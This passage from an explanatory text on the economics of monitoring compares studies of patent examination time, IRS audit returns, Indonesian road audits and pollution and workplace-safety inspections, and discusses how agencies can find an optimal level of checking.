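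Lemley then estimated what would happen if examiners spent 36 hours on each application. He assumed that the full cost of an original application, including the applicant's lawyers, would rise from $20,000 to $30,000, and that 10% fewer people would apply. The total cost of obtaining patents would rise by $1.52 billion a year. Companies spent about $2.62 billion a year on patent lawsuits and licensing. He assumed that the office would grant 10% fewer patents and that this spending would also fall by 10%, or $262 million. Each extra dollar spent on obtaining patents would save about 17 cents on lawsuits and licensing.

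Lemley's conclusion held even when some of his guesses were changed by a lot. If the extra hours removed 46% of the patents that lead to lawsuits and licences, the saving would be $1.21 billion, still less than the cost. He thought the money would do more good in court, where it could pay for over a thousand more hours of work on each patent in dispute.

#### Measuring what Lemley assumed

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, estimated the effect of examination time by following the same examiners through their promotions, using 3.9 million applications. The Patent Office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. An examiner of simple tools gets 19.7 hours at grade GS-7 of the federal pay scale and 10.2 at GS-14. The estimates control for changes in experience, year and technology. Within a technology group, applications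 are assigned to examiners largely at random, so senior examiners shouldn't receive better applications.

The same examiner granted patents about 27% more often at GS-14 than at GS-7. In *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, her written answers to the US Senate, Wasserman estimates that doubling examination time would mean about 80,000 fewer patents a year. The additional patents granted under time pressure seem to be weak. Among inventors who also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application, those whose US patents came from GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to get patents in both places.

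Applications handled at GS-14 also led to 1.78 times as many lawsuits as those handled at GS-7. Doubling the hours would therefore avoid 1 − 1/1.78, or 44%, of the lawsuits. King's earlier *Patent Examination Procedures and Patent Quality* found that legal complaints were less common where examiners put in more hours, but that correlation could have other causes.

Frakes and Wasserman compare the following annual amounts, with future savings discounted at 3% a year.

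| Effect of doubling examination time | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of examiners | $660 million |
| Saving from fewer lawsuits | $491 million |
| Saving from fewer challenges before the Patent Office's own appeal board | $112 million |
| Saving in applicants' legal fees | $301 million |
| Total saving | $904 million |

Frakes and Wasserman conclude that society should spend more on examination. But fewer lawsuits and challenges would save only $603 million, $57 million less than the examiners would cost, so the conclusion depends on the saving in applicants' fees. That saving is based on an estimate that better examination would eliminate 0.56 rounds of correspondence per application. In her answers to the Senate, Wasserman values the fee saving at $602 million, twice the amount in the table. Elsewhere in presenting the results, she and Frakes call a fee saving of zero the conservative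 assumption. The saving from lawsuits is also uncertain. Before discounting, it ranges from $432 million to $2.3 billion, depending on how much money is at stake in the many cases without a reported award.

#### Where the two estimates differ

| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted | 10% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Litigation | 10% less | 44% less |
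| Extra cost per application | $10,000 for an original application, including lawyers | About $1,500, for examiners only |
| Applicants' legal fees | Higher | Lower, or unchanged |

Changing only one of these inputs doesn't reverse Lemley's conclusion. If his $2.62 billion of lawsuits and licensing fell by 44% instead of 10%, the saving would be $1.15 billion, still below his cost of $1.52 billion. If only the extra cost changed, to $1,500 for each of his 275,000 applications, the total of about $410 million would still exceed his saving of $262 million. With both changes, doubling the time would save $1.15 billion at a cost of about $410 million. The dispute therefore depends on both what applicants' lawyers would charge and how many bad patents examiners would catch.

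There is little evidence about the lawyers. In 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner about two more hours per application, roughly 12% more than before. Lawyers' median charge for answering an examiner's objections stayed level or fell slightly between 2008 and 2012. This counts against Lemley's assumption, but the weak economy may have kept fees from rising. Wasserman replies that the median cost of patent lawsuits was also flat, which makes it less likely that a general fall in legal prices offset an increase caused by the extra time.

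Neither calculation includes the harm that bad patents do outside the legal system. Such patents can keep competitors out, raise prices and discourage later inventions, so both estimates may understate the value of more examination. But longer examination could delay good patents, as Lemley pointed out. A promotion may also change more than an examiner's hours, for example by letting the examiner approve patents without a supervisor's signature. Frakes and Wasserman's later study of drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), included gains and losses beyond legal and personnel costs.

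#### Would a smaller increase be better?

Frakes and Wasserman's estimates for the grades in between give a rough idea of the effects of increases smaller than doubling. Moving from GS-14 hours to GS-12 hours gives an examiner about a third more time and accounts for 38% of the extra hours in a full doubling. Moving on to GS-7 hours accounts for the other 62%. Dividing the costs and savings in the same way gives these amounts, in millions of dollars.

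| | GS-14 to GS-12 hours | GS-12 to GS-7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of examiners | 250 | 410 |
| Saving from fewer lawsuits | 264 | 227 |
| Saving from fewer challenges | 28 | 84 |
| Saving in applicants' legal fees | 38 | 263 |
| Total saving | 330 | 574 |

If applicants' fees fall, both steps save more than they cost. If the fees don't fall, the first step still saves $292 million at a cost of $250 million, but the second saves only $311 million at a cost of $410 million. It would then be worth increasing examiners' time by a third but not doubling it. The calculation treats all examiners as if they started at GS-14, although only about 59% of reviews come from that grade. The estimates for single grades are also imprecise, especially for challenges before the appeal board, so the true balance between the two steps could be quite different.

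### Tax audits

A tax authority can measure the revenue from its audits more easily than the Patent Office can measure the harm from bad patents. But the average revenue per audit may differ from what one more audit would raise, and some of the revenue arrives years later.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) combined the US Internal Revenue Service's internal accounts with records of individual audits. They found that, for tax years 2010 to 2014, each dollar spent on audits initially raised an average of $2.17. For taxpayers between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, it raised $3.20. Audits of this group cost more, but the additional revenue more than made up for that.

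Boning and colleagues estimated the return on one more audit from a 40% cut in the number of audits between tax years 2010 and 2014. They found that the audits the IRS gave up would have raised about the same revenue per audit as those it kept. They would have raised much less if the IRS had always started with the most promising tax returns. Giving up an audit also saved less than the average cost of an audit, so the marginal return was higher than the average return.

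Fixed costs explain how this can happen. Suppose a tax office spends $30,000 a year on overheads and $700 on each of 100 audits, and each audit raises $2,170. The average return is $2.17 per dollar. But one more audit costs only $700, because the office has already paid for its managers and computers, so it returns $3.10 per dollar. Average cost therefore makes the next audit look worse than it is, whereas it made the last of the repeated cancer tests look better than it was.

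#### Revenue in later years

An audit may also lead someone to pay more tax in later years. Boning and colleagues measured this effect using the IRS's random audits, because people the agency audits on suspicion already differ from other taxpayers. The extra tax paid in later years was at least three times what the audit itself raised.

With these later payments included, an extra dollar spent on auditing people above the 90th percentile of income returns more than $12, and an extra dollar spent on auditing people below the median returns $5. If later revenue is exactly three times the initial amount, the audit itself brings in about $3 of the $12 and $1.25 of the $5. An agency that counted only this direct revenue would think that audits of lower-income people barely covered their cost.

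These figures measure only the effect on the audited person. The return would be higher if other taxpayers heard about the audit and paid more.

#### Revenue is not the same as social benefit

Each dollar that the government collects through an audit is a dollar that a taxpayer loses, so a high return doesn't show that society would gain from more audits. Boning and colleagues therefore also assess audits by the *marginal value of public funds*. For a policy that raises money, this is the loss to taxpayers per dollar that the government gains after its own costs.

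Suppose taxpayers lose only what they pay. An audit that returns $12 per dollar spent takes $12 from taxpayers and leaves the government with $11 after expenses, so taxpayers lose $1.09 for each dollar the government gains. If the audit returns $5, the government keeps $4 and taxpayers lose $1.25 for each dollar it gains. The time and worry of being audited would add to both figures. Boning and colleagues conclude that audits raise revenue with a smaller loss of welfare than the other revenue policies they compared. So a government that needs a given amount of money has reason to raise more of it through audits, but the comparison doesn't show how much money the government should raise.

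### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes a randomized experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally checked 4% of such projects, but villages in one group learned that an audit was certain. Independent engineers then estimated the quantities and prices of everything used in each road. Olken measured missing spending as the difference between these estimates and the amounts in the village's accounts.

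The engineers assessed roads whether or not auditors had visited, so measured corruption could not rise just because more audits uncovered more of it. Making audits certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. In the 2005 version of the paper, Olken judged that this reduction was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

The basic calculation compares that reduction with the cost of the audits. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% adds 0.96 audits per project. If each dollar of missing spending is a full dollar of loss, the audits save more than they cost as long as each one costs less than 8.3% (8/0.96) of what the village spends. For a $10,000 road, the limit is about $830.

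As with taxes, however, some of the loss is a transfer, because the official's family may spend the stolen money on useful things. If a dollar spent on the road produces benefits worth $1.50, moving a stolen dollar back to the road makes society 50 cents better off, and the limit falls to about $420. A government may still prefer to count the whole dollar because it doesn't want to give any weight to a thief's gains.

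The experiment compared only two levels of auditing, so it can't show whether a level in between would be better. Suppose an audit costs 3% of a project's spending and a 50% chance of an audit would achieve seven of the eight points. Moving from 4% to 50% would then cost about 1.4% of spending and save 7%, while moving from 50% to 100% would cost another 1.5% and save only 1% more. Auditing half the projects would be the best of the three options, though auditing all of them would still be far better than auditing 4%.

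Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Greater participation had little average effect. It reduced missing wages but not missing spending on materials, which made up three-quarters of the total. He suggests that villagers may have left the monitoring to one another. A labourer who isn't paid has a personal reason to complain, while the loss from a thin layer of gravel is shared by everyone.

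### Choosing where to look

The return on another inspection depends on where the inspector goes. Two studies used random inspections to measure how much that matters.

#### Pollution inspections in India

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, ran an experiment with an environmental regulator in India. The sample was 960 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such experiments. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and had to assign the extra inspections at random. Duflo and colleagues report that compliance at these plants increased only slightly.

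The regulator's ordinary inspections were far from random, so this result alone does not show that it already inspected enough. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, and found that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the average inspection in the experimental group imposed only half as much cost on plants, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

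Suppose each inspection the regulator chooses cuts pollution by three tonnes and each random inspection cuts it by one. Adding 100 random inspections to 100 chosen ones doubles the budget but raises the total cut only from 300 tonnes to 400. If the regulator chose the extra plants itself, the total could be higher, though probably not 600 tonnes, because it would already have visited the most promising plants. The experiment's weak result therefore measures the return to random inspections, not the return to a larger budget that the regulator could spend as it liked.

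When inspectors can choose which plants to inspect, a corrupt one can spare a plant or demand a bribe. In this case, the regulator's judgement did more good than random selection. But the regulator still had poor information about the plants, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better pollution monitoring would reduce emissions.

#### Workplace safety inspections in the United States

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studies a programme in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigned some inspections at random. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries at the workplace over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. Without an inspection, a typical workplace in the programme would therefore have had about 27 over the same period.

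If an inspection costs $12,000, including the employer's spending to fix hazards, then preventing one serious injury costs $5,000. The inspection is worthwhile if such an injury causes more than $5,000 of harm. Choosing workplaces where an inspection prevents twice as many injuries would halve that threshold.

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA would have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most injuries. It would have needed about twice as many inspections to achieve the same gain without changing how it chose workplaces.

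An inspection may prevent more injuries at a safer workplace than at a more dangerous one. Preventing 5% of 40 expected injuries avoids two, while preventing 20% of 20 avoids four. An agency needs an experiment to predict how an inspection will change a workplace, but it can predict injuries from past records alone. Johnson and colleagues found that inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many as the ideal choice of workplaces. An agency could therefore get most of the gain without running an experiment.

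Both predictions are based on data from workplaces in the randomized programme, and other workplaces may respond differently. Johnson and colleagues examine this possibility in an appendix, along with the social cost of a serious injury.

Better targeting can also reduce the optimal number of checks. The invoice office went from reviewing every invoice to reviewing 30% of them once it knew which groups were riskier. An agency that improves its targeting may likewise find that its last few inspections are no longer worth making, because it has already inspected the places where inspections do the most good.

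### From a measured return to an optimal level

| Study | Change compared | Benefit measured | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frakes and Wasserman | The same examiners with up to twice as much time | Legal costs avoided | Harm from bad patents outside the legal system |
| Boning and colleagues | 40% fewer audits, and random audits | Tax revenue, now and later | Effects on people whom the IRS did not audit |
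| Olken | A 4% or 100% chance of an audit | Reduction in missing spending | The effect of levels in between |
| Duflo and colleagues | Twice as many inspections, with the extra ones random | Compliance and pollution | The effect of doubling chosen inspections, which requires a model |
| Johnson and colleagues | A random inspection or none | Serious injuries prevented | How the benefit changes as inspections become more common |

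The last three comparisons and the estimate of later tax payments are more convincing than a comparison of closely monitored places with neglected ones, because they use random assignment. The evidence from examiners' promotions and from the cut in tax audits requires more assumptions, but it shows how returns change across the levels of monitoring that the agencies use.

An agency should expand its monitoring if the next dollar spent on it avoids more than a dollar of loss. How far it should expand depends on how quickly the return falls as the budget grows, which can't be inferred from a single measurement at today's budget. Suppose the next dollar now avoids $12 of loss. If the return is inversely proportional to the budget, it falls to $1 when the budget is twelve times as large. If the return instead halves each time the budget grows by 14% of its present size, it falls to $1 when the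 budget is only about 1.5 times as large.

Revenue per audit was about the same for the audits that the IRS cut as for those it kept, which suggests that it could restore them without much fall in revenue per audit. This may not hold for a budget several times larger than the 2010 budget, because auditors might then have to examine tax returns with hardly any tax to recover.

An agency can get closer to the optimum by expanding monitoring in steps and measuring the return on each. Randomly assigning several levels of monitoring would show where the benefit levels off. Olken's study could not show this because it compared only two levels. The agency would also need to include the slower benefits before judging a step. If it counted only the money collected immediately from audits of lower-income taxpayers, it would stop expanding at a measured return of about $1.25, when the full return was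 $5.
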